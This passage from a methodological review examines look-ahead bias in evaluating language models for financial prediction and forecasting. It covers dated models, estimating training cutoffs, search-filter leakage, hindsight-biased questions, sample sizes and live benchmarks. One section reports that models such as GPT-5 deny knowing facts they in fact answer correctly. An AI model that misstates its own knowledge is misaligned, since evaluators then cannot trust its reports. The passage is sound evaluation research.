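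Another check uses perplexity, which is high when a model assigns low probability to the words of a text. Yan and colleagues measured it on company headlines from each quarter. For the model with a 2020 cutoff, perplexity began to rise steadily around 2020, and the other models showed the same pattern at their own cutoffs. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), a study of a dated model of classical Chinese, recommends comparing such a rise with the perplexity of a control model, since later text may be harder for any model to predict.

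Averages can also hide individual leaks. Talkie's perplexity on descriptions of historical events was higher, on average, for events after 1930, as it would be for a model without leaks. Yet Talkie had still learned about the United Nations. A rise in perplexity shows roughly where most of the training text ends, but it does not rule out later text in the training data.

### Comparing a clean model with a leaky one

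A family of dated models lets researchers compare two models that differ mainly in their cutoffs. Yan and colleagues had their models classify 61,290 company headlines from 2014 to 2024 as good, bad or neutral for the share price. They first gave each headline to the model whose cutoff was the year before, then repeated the test using the 2024 model for every headline.

A one-standard-deviation improvement in the signal was associated with a next-day return 28.3 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) higher with the clean models and 33.0 higher with the 2024 model. A strategy of buying shares with good news and betting against those with bad news had a Sharpe ratio (average return divided by volatility) of 3.20 with the clean models and 3.65 with the 2024 model.

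Yan and colleagues also report a much larger "lookahead premium" of 26.4 basis points. To obtain it, they split the leaky signal $s^b$ into the clean signal $s^f$ and the difference between the two, then estimated how well each part predicted the next-day return $r$:

$$r = \beta_1 s^f + \beta_2\,(s^b - s^f) + \text{other terms}.$$

The 26.4 basis points are the return associated with a one-standard-deviation change in the difference, $s^b - s^f$. Leakage raised the overall effect by only 4.7 basis points.

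The premium is also weaker evidence of leakage than its t-statistic of 10.65 suggests. Suppose both models were clean and equally good, but each misread different headlines. Combining their answers would then predict returns better than either alone, with equal weight $a$ on each:

$$a\,s^f + a\,s^b = 2a\,s^f + a\,(s^b - s^f).$$

So even without leakage, $\beta_2$ would equal $a$, which is positive. Training a second clean model with the same cutoff but a different random starting point would show how much of the premium comes from adding a second model's prediction. The smaller rise of 4.7 basis points avoids this problem, though it could partly reflect better training text in later years.

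Kelly and colleagues found no such clear advantage for leaky models. They used their models to turn news articles into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's content, and used the embeddings to build share portfolios for January 2014 to May 2020. They processed each year's articles with the previous year's model and estimated the portfolio weights on an expanding window of past data, so both the embeddings and the weights followed the pseudo-out-of-sample design.

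They then replaced the yearly models with the final one, which had trained on text from the whole period. The resulting portfolio earned 3.7% a year beyond what the clean portfolio's returns could explain, but the standard error was 3.7 points, so the gain could easily be chance. Among the instruction-tuned versions, the clean model did better. Its portfolio earned 11.3% a year that the leaky portfolio's returns could not explain, while the leaky portfolio earned 4.5% a year that the clean one's returns could not explain.

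The difference between the two studies may come from the task. When Yan and colleagues tested the 4-billion-parameter base model on their headlines, the leaky version had a small advantage, 32.7 basis points against 29.6. Their prompt asked directly about the share price, so a remembered price move could supply the answer. When a portfolio is built from embeddings, such a memory has no direct way to affect the result. Kelly and colleagues similarly suggest that later text may change a model's embeddings without making them more useful for predicting returns.

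Kelly and colleagues call their clean portfolios "fully tradable". This is true of the news they used, but no investor in 2014 had a 4-billion-parameter language model, and the transformer architecture it uses dates from 2017. The result is evidence that the news contained useful information, which is what matters for separating recall from reasoning, but it does not show that anyone could have earned those returns.

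### One model, two periods

Another approach is to compare the same model's performance in periods inside and outside its training data. In *Look-Ahead-Bench*, Benhenda (2026) had language models manage portfolios of five technology stocks (Apple, Microsoft, Alphabet, Nvidia and Tesla) from April to September 2021 and from July to December 2024. Holding the stocks would have returned about 25% in each period. The table shows by how many percentage points some of the strategies beat or trailed that return.

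| Strategy | 2021 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +13.8 | −3.4 | −17.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +19.3 | +4.0 | −15.3 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | +20.7 | −1.0 | −21.8 |
| Pitinf-Small | −0.3 | +0.1 | +0.3 |
| Pitinf-Large | +6.0 | +7.3 | +1.3 |
| Buying recent winners | +8.0 | +5.8 | −2.2 |
| Buying recent losers | −4.6 | −15.4 | −10.8 |
| Random trading | −13.9 | −24.2 | −10.3 |
| Following moving averages | −27.8 | −17.8 | +9.9 |

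Benhenda attributes the declines of the three standard models to look-ahead bias. The Pitinf models, commercial systems with a stated effective cutoff of January 2020, held steady. Leakage would produce this pattern, and a gain of about 20 points over the market in six months of 2021 is suspicious in itself.

The trading rules in the lower rows are the main reason for caution. They have no memory of any outcome, yet their results changed by between −10.8 and +9.9 points, so the two periods were not equally easy to trade even though market returns were similar. The three standard models' results fell further than those of any rule, but all three models traded the same five stocks with the same software, so their declines are closer to one piece of evidence than to three.

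The models' training cutoffs also cause problems. DeepSeek's stated cutoff is July 2024, the month the later period begins, so its training data may include some of that period. The Pitinf models' cutoff comes before both periods, so their results can't show whether performance drops once the test period falls outside the training data. Their stable results are some evidence that outdated knowledge didn't cause the other models' declines, since the Pitinf models' knowledge was much older by 2024. But Pitinf-Small almost exactly matched the return from holding the stocks, and a model that makes few active bets would look stable whether or not its training data covered the test period.

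Benhenda also argues that larger standard models did worse in the later period because stronger memories misled them. The figures do not support this, since Llama's 70B version beat its 8B version in 2024. A more convincing test would need many periods and stocks, as Benhenda acknowledges, and clean controls to show how much the market had changed. The stocks would still have to be chosen carefully, because someone picking five technology companies today knows which ones became giants. Xia and colleagues found that only 48 of their 80 trading studies reported any control for this kind of selection.

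### Can a small model stand in for a large one?

The main objection to dated models is that they are too weak to reveal much about the systems people use. Kelly and colleagues say that avoiding look-ahead bias reduces performance "very little", but their 2024 model averages 58.1% on seven tests of language and common sense, against 69.2% for Gemma-3-4B, a model of similar size with no date restriction. Yan and colleagues report that the latest instruction-tuned models of all three finance families score 23% to 25% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects where guessing would score 25%. Ordinary models of about one billion parameters do hardly any better, so much of the problem is the finance models' small size.

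More training would help, but the supply of old text limits it. Levine and colleagues estimate they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT, which is far behind today's best systems. The weakness also depends on how evaluators ask for answers. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models represent English-language settings from 1831 to 1930. Models trained only on historical text did best when scored on the probabilities they gave to possible answers, but they could not compete with commercial models when writing their own answers. This suggests evaluators should ask a dated model for probabilities over a fixed set of outcomes instead of a written forecast.

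Tests on small models may also understate how much leakage helps large ones. He et al. compared versions of ChronoGPT-Instruct with different cutoffs, found that the latest did not perform best in every period, and concluded that look-ahead bias was modest. But Yan et al. found that ChronoGPT was weak at predicting returns from headlines, and that its latest version had no significant premium. A model that makes little use of a headline may also make little use of what it remembers, so the lack of a leakage effect in such a model is weak evidence about a more capable one.

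He and colleagues reply that a weak clean model can still provide a lower bound. They had ChronoGPT-Instruct classify company news from January 2007 to July 2023, always using the previous year's version. A portfolio based on these classifications had a Sharpe ratio of 0.95. Portfolios based on two ordinary models with more parameters and much more training, Qwen-1.5-1.8B-Chat and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, reached 1.53 and 1.76. Dividing 0.95 by these figures gives 62% and 54%, which He and colleagues interpret as the minimum share of the apparent predictability that does not depend on leakage.

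The argument assumes that the larger model, without leakage, would have done at least as well as the small one. If $S$ is the Sharpe ratio, then

$$S_{\text{honest}} \ge S_{\text{dated}} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad S_{\text{observed}} - S_{\text{honest}} \;\le\; S_{\text{observed}} - S_{\text{dated}}.$$

For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the inflation would therefore be at most $1.76 - 0.95 = 0.81$. It could also be zero, if the larger model's greater ability explains the whole gap.

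The assumption is plausible but not guaranteed. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, whose training data may postdate much of the period, had a Sharpe ratio of only 0.38, so an ordinary model can do worse than a dated one. With about 16.5 years of returns, each Sharpe ratio also has a standard error of roughly 0.25, so the 54% figure, which estimates a lower bound, could be too high by chance.

If a dated model predicts well, an evaluator can say that the information available at the time was enough to make useful forecasts. A larger model may still have recalled the outcomes, even if it could have predicted them from that information. If the dated model fails, the evaluator learns less, because the task may have been impossible without hindsight or the model may have been too weak.

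## How can an evaluator find out when a model's knowledge ends?

An evaluator can use the developer's stated cutoff, test what the model knows about each month, or fall back on the model's release date. Only the release date sets a firm limit, because a model cannot have trained on text written after its release. Knowledge tests show when recall weakens, which can be months or years before the date of the last training text.

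### What developers state

Developers publish cutoffs to warn users that answers about later events may be unreliable. Paleka and colleagues point out that cutoffs are not meant to help evaluators separate training data from test data. A stated cutoff may cover only pretraining, the main stage of training, even if the developer collected user feedback for post-training after that date.

Anthropic describes Claude Haiku 4.5's knowledge as reliable up to February 2025, but says its training data run to July 2025. An evaluator who relied on the February date would treat five months of possible leakage as clean. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap for GPT-6 Astra. Its official knowledge cutoff is April 30, 2026, but OpenAI discloses that it collected some of the training data "no later than August 6", so the data may include three more months of text.

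Alibaba publishes no cutoffs for its Qwen models, according to *Where Research Ideation Begins* (2026). *Re-Search* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's public summary for V4-Flash gives a date of about May 2025, but only for some of the data. For models without a stated cutoff, *BlindToChange* (2026), a test of AI agents, uses January 2026, the latest cutoff reported for any other model it tests.

A model can also get newer facts from its system prompt, the instructions a developer places before a conversation. Paleka and colleagues cite a leaked prompt for Anthropic's Claude app that mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, although the model's cutoff was November 2024.

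An evaluator cannot reliably find out when a model's knowledge ends just by asking it. GPT-4o denied knowing about any events after October 2023, its stated cutoff. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November, it correctly dated a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping to November 15. This could have been a guess, since the press was already discussing the visit in October.

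*LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that a model's denials of knowledge are unreliable. The researchers gave GPT-5 multiple-choice questions about past economic figures, share prices and Federal Reserve decisions. When GPT-5 said it did not know a fact from before its measured cutoff, it still chose the right answer 75% of the time, compared with about 27% for guessing.

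### Perplexity on dated text

A more direct test uses the probabilities a model assigns to text from different dates. For a text of $N$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_N$, perplexity is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right).$$

A perplexity of 10 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Text resembling the training data usually has lower perplexity.

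In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) used perplexity to estimate a model's "effective cutoff", which can differ from one source of text to another. For Wikipedia, they collected a version of about 5,000 heavily edited pages for every month from April 2016 to April 2023. They measured perplexity on the first 512 tokens of each version, dropped the highest and lowest 2.5% of results in each month, and averaged the rest. They took the month with the lowest average as the effective cutoff.

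This worked well for models trained on the Pile, an open dataset with a Wikipedia copy from March 2020. Their perplexity was lowest in exactly that month. But for RedPajama, whose training data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, perplexity was lowest in mid-2019.

Because RedPajama's training data are public, Cheng and colleagues could look for the reason. More than 80% of the Wikipedia documents they found there were versions from before 2023. Many came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, whose recent collections still contain a lot of old text. Developers try to remove duplicates, but their software misses copies that differ only in details such as spacing or citation numbers. Old versions of a page can therefore appear several times while the newest appears once.

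The method thus finds the version of Wikipedia that the model saw most, which may be much older than the latest version it saw. In a leakage audit, an evaluator who took 2019 as RedPajama's cutoff would wrongly consider questions about 2021 clean, although the model had trained on Wikipedia articles from 2023.

In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) compared such estimates with the known cutoffs of 13 models that had not yet gone through post-training, and found an average error of 2.71 years. Their own test gives a model phrases such as "In 2022 there", varying the year, and finds the first year for which "is" or "will" is a more probable next word than "was". This reduced the average error to 0.85 years, which is still too large for an evaluator choosing a test period of a few months. Both methods need the model's token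 probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide.

### Questions about dated facts

An evaluator with only ordinary access to a model can ask it about news from each month and see when the answers get worse. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, had a language model draft about 8,400 questions from news articles published between 2021 and 2025. They checked the drafts by hand and kept 1,713 whose answers were hard to predict, about seven for each week of news. One question is who was fatally shot outside a New York hotel on December 4, 2024. The model that drafted the questions also grades each answer from 0 to 2.

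An algorithm called PELT then looks for change points, the dates on which the average score shifts. It divides the scores, in date order, into segments and chooses the number $m$ and positions $\tau_1, \dots, \tau_m$ of the change points that minimise

$$\sum_{j=0}^{m} C(\text{scores from } \tau_j \text{ to } \tau_{j+1}) + \beta m.$$

The cost $C$ is low when the scores in a segment stay close to their average. The penalty $\beta$ stops the algorithm from adding a change point for every random fluctuation.

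Pęzik and colleagues report three different cutoff dates for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B. The model's average score fell from 0.72 to 0.19 in September 2023, OpenAI declared a cutoff of July 2024, and the model gave September 2021 when asked. Events from the ten months between the drop in score and the declared cutoff are not safe for testing. The model did poorly even on earlier news, so it could have trained on some text from those months and still failed most questions about them.

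Some models have several change points. Claude Sonnet 4's score dropped from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023 and to 0.05 in December 2024, close to its stated cutoff of January 2025. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that such steps may reflect separate training phases. However, in their results, more than a dozen models from nine developers have a change point in February 2023. Nine developers are unlikely to have all changed their training data at the same point, so the questions may have become harder.

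Li and colleagues check for this by giving the same questions to older models, whose training ended before any of the events. Their benchmark has 9,000 multiple-choice questions on Chinese and US finance, 200 for each month from January 2023 to September 2026. They date each question by when the fact became public, so a September inflation figure published in October belongs to October. GPT-6 Astra's accuracy fell by 50.2 percentage points between the first and last four months of its test window, while the older models' fell by 3.9 points.

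Accepting "I don't know" as an answer, as LLMLagBench does, can also affect the estimated cutoff. On questions from January to September 2026, Astra answered 53.8% correctly when it had to choose an option, but declined to answer 96.4% of the time when it could. A test that scored those refusals as ignorance could place the cutoff much too early.

### Why the estimates disagree

Meta states a cutoff of December 2023 for its Llama 3.1 and 3.3 models. The table compares this date with the results of five tests. One of them, from *HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026), finds the month after which a model stops recalling how the market moved.

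| Test | Model | Estimated end of knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on Wikipedia versions | Llama 3.1 8B | May 2019 |
| Exact financial figures and Fed decisions | Llama 3.3 70B | Mid-2021 |
| Verb tense after a date | Llama 3.1 8B | April 2023 |
| News questions | Llama 3.3 70B | September 2023 |
| Direction of the market | Llama 3.1 70B | December 2023 |

Model size may explain some of the spread, but the kind of fact also matters. The mid-2021 estimate comes from Qian and colleagues, whose test uses numerical options about one typical monthly change apart. A model could know that inflation fell sharply in a given year, which would be enough to improve a forecast, and still fail to pick the exact rate for June.

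Qian and colleagues conclude that relying on Llama 3.3's stated cutoff excludes ten quarters that came after the model's knowledge had faded. Using those quarters for a backtest would still be a mistake, because the model could answer many news questions about them. As in other recall tests, wrong answers do not prove that the model lacks the information.

Stated dates can also be too early. Li and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy did not reach its final low level until June 2026, four months after the official cutoff of February 16. When they repeated the analysis on 1,000 resampled sets of questions, the middle 90% of the estimates ran from March to June. For Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the measured cutoff fell in the stated month.

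A model's knowledge usually declines gradually before its cutoff. Claude Haiku 5.5's accuracy began to fall for events from October 2025, eight months before its stated cutoff of June 2026, because people had had less time to write about those last months online.

### The release date as an upper bound

Using the model's release date avoids most of these problems. If a developer released a model on September 3, 2026, its weights cannot contain news from September 4, whatever it was trained on. Anyone can download an open-weight model and keep an unchanged copy, so the release date remains valid for that copy.

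Pęzik and colleagues consider the release date a less reliable bound on a model's knowledge if the model runs only on a company's servers, although Paleka and colleagues note that most providers do not change a version's weights after release. A developer may update a model without changing its name, and a new system prompt or a search tool can add later facts without changing the weights. Evaluators should therefore use a fixed version, turn off search and record the date of the test.

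Using only events after the release date also reduces the available test data. For Llama 3.3 70B, released in December 2024, this excludes almost a year of events after the stated cutoff. For GPT-6 Astra it excludes only about four months, and the disclosed August data are a good reason to exclude those months.

### What a financial data audit can check

In finance, a point-in-time audit checks when each piece of data became available. Enron, for example, restated its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002, and Paleka and colleagues note that many databases no longer carry the original figures. A backtest set in 2000 would have to use the original numbers. If $a_i$ is the time at which item $i$ became available and $t$ is the as-of date, the auditor checks that

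$$\max_i a_i \le t.$$

An evaluator can remove any item that fails the check and run the forecast again. Jia uses the same principle to build the economic data given to language models, taking each month's figures from ALFRED, an archive of data vintages.

An evaluator cannot run the same check on a model whose training data are secret, because they have no list of documents to examine. Even if they knew of a late document, they could not delete it from a finished model. The evaluator can audit each item in the prompt, but has to infer what is in the model's weights from its behavior.

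### What trading papers report

Many researchers do not report enough for a reader to judge even the basic dates. *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs* (Zhang, November 2026) audited 91 papers on trading with language models. Zhang fixed the list of papers, the coding rules, five hypotheses and the analysis script before coding began. Language models then coded the papers and had to support each entry with a quotation, which a script checked against the text. A second coder, working blind, recoded how a sample of 18 papers handled leakage and agreed with the first on 89% of them.

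Of the 91 papers, 75 tested a trading strategy. In 24 of these, the model's cutoff was known to precede the test period, and in 22 it was known not to. The other 29 papers did not include enough information to tell, though some of those models may have cutoffs published elsewhere. Of the 51 papers in the last two groups, 50 did not use a test after the cutoff, live trading, or a dated model.

The test periods were also short, with a median of 12 months among the 69 papers that gave a length, and 18 papers used six months or less. Ignoring trading costs is a separate problem from leakage, but it can also make an unprofitable strategy look profitable. Of the 75 papers, 38 deducted no costs, 30 used a flat rate and only seven estimated costs from market data.

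The papers came from a curated collection, so the shares may not hold for the whole field. Zhang also sells research tools in this area, but he released the codes and quotations so others can check them.

### What a wrong cutoff does to a test

Suppose a model's Brier score without leakage is 0.20 in every period, and leakage improves it by $L = 0.05$ on every question from before the true cutoff. An evaluator compares the six months before the assumed cutoff with the six months after it.

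If the true cutoff is four months later than assumed, leakage also affects four of the six supposedly clean months. With a share $f$ of the later questions affected, the difference between the two periods is

$$L - fL = (1-f)L,$$

which here is about 0.017 instead of 0.05. The later period's score is about 0.167, so the evaluator reports an inflated score as clean and also underestimates the leakage.

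If the true cutoff is four months *earlier* than assumed, four of the six months in the first period are free of leakage. The difference again shrinks to 0.017, but the later period's score is the leakage-free 0.20. Assuming too late a cutoff therefore wastes usable questions and can hide leakage in the comparison, but it does not inflate the final score. Methods that look for a jump in forecast loss at the cutoff are vulnerable to both errors.

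Jia found a case of a boundary set too early. He removed the dates from monthly economic data and asked models to work out when the data were from. One model appeared to correctly date 11 of 16 snapshots (69%) from after the cutoff used for all models. But nine of the 17 months in that period fell within the model's own measured memory. On the later months alone, it dated only three of eight correctly (38%). The samples are tiny, but the 69% figure clearly can't be treated as the result of a test without memory.

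### Choosing a safer test period

The simplest remedy is to leave a gap between the model's stated cutoff and the events tested. Paleka and colleagues recommend a few months. GPT-5.6 Sol would need a gap of about four months, if its measured date is right. Where a knowledge test and the developer's documents give different dates, the later one is safer, and the release date is safer than either.

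*WorldReasoner* (2026), a forecasting benchmark, also excludes questions that were already open before a model's cutoff, because the training data may contain partial information about how they would resolve. This rule removes many long-running questions.

An evaluator can also repeat the analysis with later starting dates. In the invented example, moving the six-month test period forward one month at a time would worsen the score from 0.167 to 0.175, 0.183, 0.192 and then 0.200, where it would stay. A score that worsens and then levels off suggests that the first starting date was too early. Real scores will be noisier and may keep getting worse as the events become more recent, so the evaluator should run a much older model on the same questions for comparison.

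The cutoff should also match the topic. For Claude Haiku 5.5, Li and colleagues measured a boundary of March 2026 for market-wide price movements, June for industry news, and August, the latest month their method could return, for economic and policy news. A test should start after the latest boundary for any topic that could reveal the answer. For share price forecasts, March would be too early, because knowing what later happened to interest rates or an industry can help a model guess what happened to share prices.

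## Are events after the cutoff free of leakage?

The outcomes of events after a model's true training cutoff cannot leak through training, because they did not exist when training ended. They can still leak through web search or the evaluator's choice of questions. Recent events also provide few questions, so a test without any leakage may be too small to show much.

### What frozen weights rule out

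This guarantee holds only for a model with no search tools and no later training, which Zhang and Stadie call a frozen model. It doesn't require the training data or a twin, but it does require the right cutoff. The as-of date should also fall after the cutoff, which it didn't for GPT-4o on the GDP question.

*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) uses 287 questions with an as-of date of July 1, 2026. Developers released most of the tested models after that date, so the researchers checked how well the models did without search. The best model had a Brier score of about 0.20, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%, and Wang and colleagues concluded that no model appeared to know the outcomes.

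A score of 0.20 rules out wholesale recall but not partial recall. A model that recalled 55 of the 287 outcomes and answered 50% to the rest would get the same score. Ordinary forecasting skill is the more likely explanation, but one of the tested models was GPT-6 Astra, whose training data may run into August 2026.

### Why date filters on search engines fail

Most forecasting systems search the web, and in a backtest the usual safeguard is to ask the search engine for pages dated before the as-of date. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) audited this safeguard on resolved Metaculus questions. They used each question's opening date as the as-of date and collected about 100 pages per question. A language model, gpt-oss-120b, then rated how much information from after that date each page contained.

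| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 393 | 389 |
| Pages retrieved | 38,879 | 34,454 |
| Pages with later information | 33.2% | 34.5% |
| Questions with at least one major clue | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| Questions with at least one page revealing the answer | 41.0% | 54.8% |

The ratings are imperfect. They matched human labels exactly on 76% of 134 documents, though most disagreements were between neighbouring scores.

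Some pages leak because their owners keep updating them. For a question about whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024, with an as-of date in November 2021, Google returned a missile database that was first published in 2017 but now included launches up to 2023. Google also returned a 2016 article with no later information in its text, but a "related articles" box beside it mentioned a launch in December 2023.

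Checking the date printed on a page does not rule out leakage. One page gave 2020 as its last update but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. An omission can also reveal the answer. One question asked whether there would be a US-Iran war by 2024, and a timeline of conflict between the two countries that ran to 2025 listed no war, so the answer was almost certainly no.

Leakage is worse for older questions because pages have had longer to change. More than 46% of pages contained later information for as-of dates in 2021 and 2022, compared with about 27% for 2025. *TEMPO* (2026) reports the same failure in a stock-ranking task, where financial news about later developments passed a strict date filter.

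To measure the effect on scores, El Lahib and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b forecast 93 questions from 2025, after its cutoff. Its Brier score was 0.244 without any pages and 0.242 with pages free of later information. With only the pages that contained major clues or the answer, it was 0.108.

The drop of 0.134 is probably larger than the inflation in a typical backtest. All 93 questions had at least one page that revealed the answer, and the model got the leaky pages without the 70 or so clean ones that would normally accompany them. The same model also judged which pages were leaky, with the outcome in its prompt. If it sometimes mistook a correct old prediction for later information, the "leaky" set would contain some legitimate evidence that happened to be right.

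Search can also leak later information when every page it returns is old, because a current search engine ranks old pages by what people have since come to care about. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" with results limited to before 2020, and pages about US politics ranked highly, although the date became linked to US politics only with the Capitol riot in 2021. A filter that examines pages one at a time cannot detect this, because each page is legitimate.

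### Filters and frozen archives

*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) combined four defences against leakage. The search engine filtered by date, a language model removed results that contained later information, data tools returned only observations from before the as-of date, and the system blocked web addresses that might show the resolution. A different language model then audited 2,272 search results. It flagged 341 as leaks, and the filter had removed 320 of them. The audit flagged only 1.5% of the results that reached the forecaster.

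That low rate is per page, and the forecaster read about 18 results for each question on which it searched the web. At least one flagged result got through on 14 of those 76 questions, or 18%. Evaluators should therefore report exposure per question as well as per page. Some of the flags were mistakes, and Murphy did not measure how much the flagged pages changed the forecasts.

The filter also removed 30% of the results that the auditor considered clean. Losing clean pages makes forecasting harder, but Paleka and colleagues point out that filtering can also make a forecaster look better than it is. Suppose an article published before an election predicted the wrong winner, and its publisher later added the result. A filter that discards the updated page also removes misleading evidence that a forecaster at the time would have had to weigh.

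A frozen archive avoids updates altogether. Wang and colleagues used about 20 million news pages crawled before July 1, 2026, and Wikipedia revisions from before that date. Their search tool ranks these pages by matching words and takes its word statistics only from the archived documents, so later events cannot affect the order.

An archive contains only what someone collected, so Wang and colleagues added live web pages screened by a language model. The model was not given the question or the answer, so it could not select pages for agreeing with the outcome. It withheld 16% of 302,561 pages. Wang and colleagues repeated 3,087 of its reviews with more reasoning and found that 14 pages it had passed disclosed later information. This check would miss any leak that the model fails to detect both with and without the extra reasoning.

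With these protections, search still improved the Brier scores of all eight models that could use it. So even though clean pages didn't help in El Lahib and colleagues' test, we can't conclude that all gains from search come from leaks.

### Questions chosen with hindsight

The choice of questions can give away answers, as with Queen Elizabeth's 100th birthday, even if the model has an early cutoff and no search tool. Paleka and colleagues found a similar question in a dataset by Halawi and colleagues of questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024. The question was whether Sudan would experience a civil war before 2036, and it could have resolved that early only as a "yes".

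Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in that dataset had resolved early in this way. In another dataset, by Tao and colleagues, at least 10% of the questions were trivial for anyone who knew that they had resolved by August 2024. Paleka and colleagues propose using a question only if the evaluator could verify *every possible resolution* at the time of the test. For a question with a deadline, this means waiting until the deadline has passed, even if the event happened long before.

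The rule does not help when a question's wording reflects what happened. Dai and colleagues' news-based set includes a question on whether a body would be found in a trash can on one particular block in Detroit in early November 2024, which nobody would have thought to ask in October. Paleka and colleagues trained a small 2021 language model on earlier questions from this set and gave it no news. It chose the right answer out of four up to 80% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

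Wang and colleagues reduce this problem by generating many of their questions from published release calendars. One question is whether the first estimate of UK growth in the second quarter of 2026 would exceed the 0.6% first reported for the previous quarter. A fixed rule sets the threshold from figures already public at the as-of date, so the outcome cannot influence it. The method is not yet fully automatic, and they acknowledge that some questions in the first release were written with the outcomes visible.

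Even a well-designed archive can be paired with a biased set of questions. In *Hindcast*, Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026) let models search 18.3 million Reddit posts and comments, and a database rule blocked anything written after the as-of date. But they first had a language model rate how strongly the archive supported the side that turned out to be right, and they kept only the markets where that support was strong. Search lowered the Brier scores of eight of nine models on the resulting 216 questions. The benefit would probably be smaller on markets chosen without knowledge of the outcome, because old discussion would more often be absent or misleading.

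### How many questions a test needs

The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true difference that a test of a given size would usually find. Zhang and Stadie set it at 2.8 standard errors. This corresponds to an 80% chance of finding the difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level (1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8). For $n$ independent questions,

$$\text{minimum detectable effect} = 2.8 \times \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}},$$

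where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the difference being measured, from one question to the next.

Suppose two models answer the same questions, and the difference between their Brier scores has a standard deviation of 0.25. To detect an average difference of 0.03, the evaluator needs

$$n = \left(\frac{2.8 \times 0.25}{0.03}\right)^2 \approx 540$$

questions. Detecting the 0.017-point gap that separated the best AI systems from superforecasters in late 2025 would take about 1,700.

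These figures assume independent outcomes, but a single event can decide many questions at once. Paleka and colleagues give the example of the 2024 US presidential election, which affected many political and economic questions about 2025. If questions come in groups of $m$ and the score differences within a group have correlation $\rho$, the required number of questions grows by a factor of roughly $1 + (m-1)\rho$. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, it rises from 540 to about 1,030.

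Many published comparisons are much smaller. Wang and colleagues report that their leading agents matched the market consensus on 54 questions linked to the prediction market Polymarket. If the standard deviation were again 0.25, a test of that size could reliably detect only differences of about 0.095 or more, so the agents could still be substantially better or worse than the market.

Similarly, a test that finds no leakage limits how large the leakage could be but doesn't show that there is none, as Zhang and Stadie point out. Their main comparisons of commercial models had minimum detectable effects of 0.05 to 0.11, so some could have missed an effect as large as that of planting 64 documents per question.

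### Live benchmarks

A live benchmark records forecasts before the outcomes exist, so the outcomes cannot leak through training data, search results or hindsight in the choice of questions. According to Epoch AI, ForecastBench does this with questions taken from prediction markets and questions generated from databases of share prices, economic statistics and armed conflicts.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute found that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The finding rests on one-sided p-values of 0.41 for a system from Cassi AI, 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. These values are too high to reject equal accuracy, but they do not establish that the systems are as accurate as superforecasters. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters have not competed since 2024, so the two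 sides answered different questions. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and has a stake in the result, but the objection is sound. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026.

Market questions raise a separate problem, because many systems receive the current market price along with the question. The price is legitimate information, but a system that copies it will score well without reasoning about the question. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared ForecastBench's entrants with the prices they had received. As of August 2026, 442 had done worse than the price, and none had beaten it after a correction for the 527 forecasters on the benchmark.

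*LiveMacroEval*, a benchmark for economic statistics, has a different weakness. In *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had four AI agents estimate 16 US indicators every hour until the official figures came out. Their score weights each indicator by its past effect on share prices and is set so that the consensus of professional economists scores zero. For figures released between December 2025 and May 2026, GPT-5 scored +0.004, effectively a tie with the consensus. In July and August 2026, a team of agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored +0.020, while the same model working alone scored −0.080.

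The agents produced hundreds of thousands of estimates in the first period, but these covered fewer than 100 official releases. A single GDP figure settled 1,423 of GPT-5's simulated hourly bets. More frequent forecasts of the same releases therefore add little statistical power. Zhao and colleagues also let the agents continue for five days after a release, and the estimates jumped to the published value. In a backtest, the estimates of an agent with unrestricted search would also jump to the published value.

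Sport supplies outcomes faster, though still not many. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Guo (2026) had four agents forecast all 104 matches. None had a better Brier score than the betting market. The agents picked the same most likely result in 92% of matches, so only about eight matches could show which agents picked better.

Delay also affects which questions can be scored. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that only a fraction of ForecastBench's questions have resolved, and that these are mostly database questions with the shortest horizons. A model that predicts next week's share prices well may not be good at longer-range questions, such as whether a war will start next year.

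Systems that enter at different times also answer different questions. In April 2026, the ForecastBench leaderboard scored Cassi's system on 1,621 questions and the superforecasters on 577. The benchmark adjusts for difficulty, but comparing systems on shared questions is more reliable. Murphy found that question difficulty accounted for 62% of the variation in performance. His own system scored 73.3 over two rounds, on a scale where 100 is perfect, while xAI's Grok 4.20 had entered only one round and scored 70.5. On the questions both had answered, the gap shrank from 2.8 points to 1.4, which could easily be due to chance.

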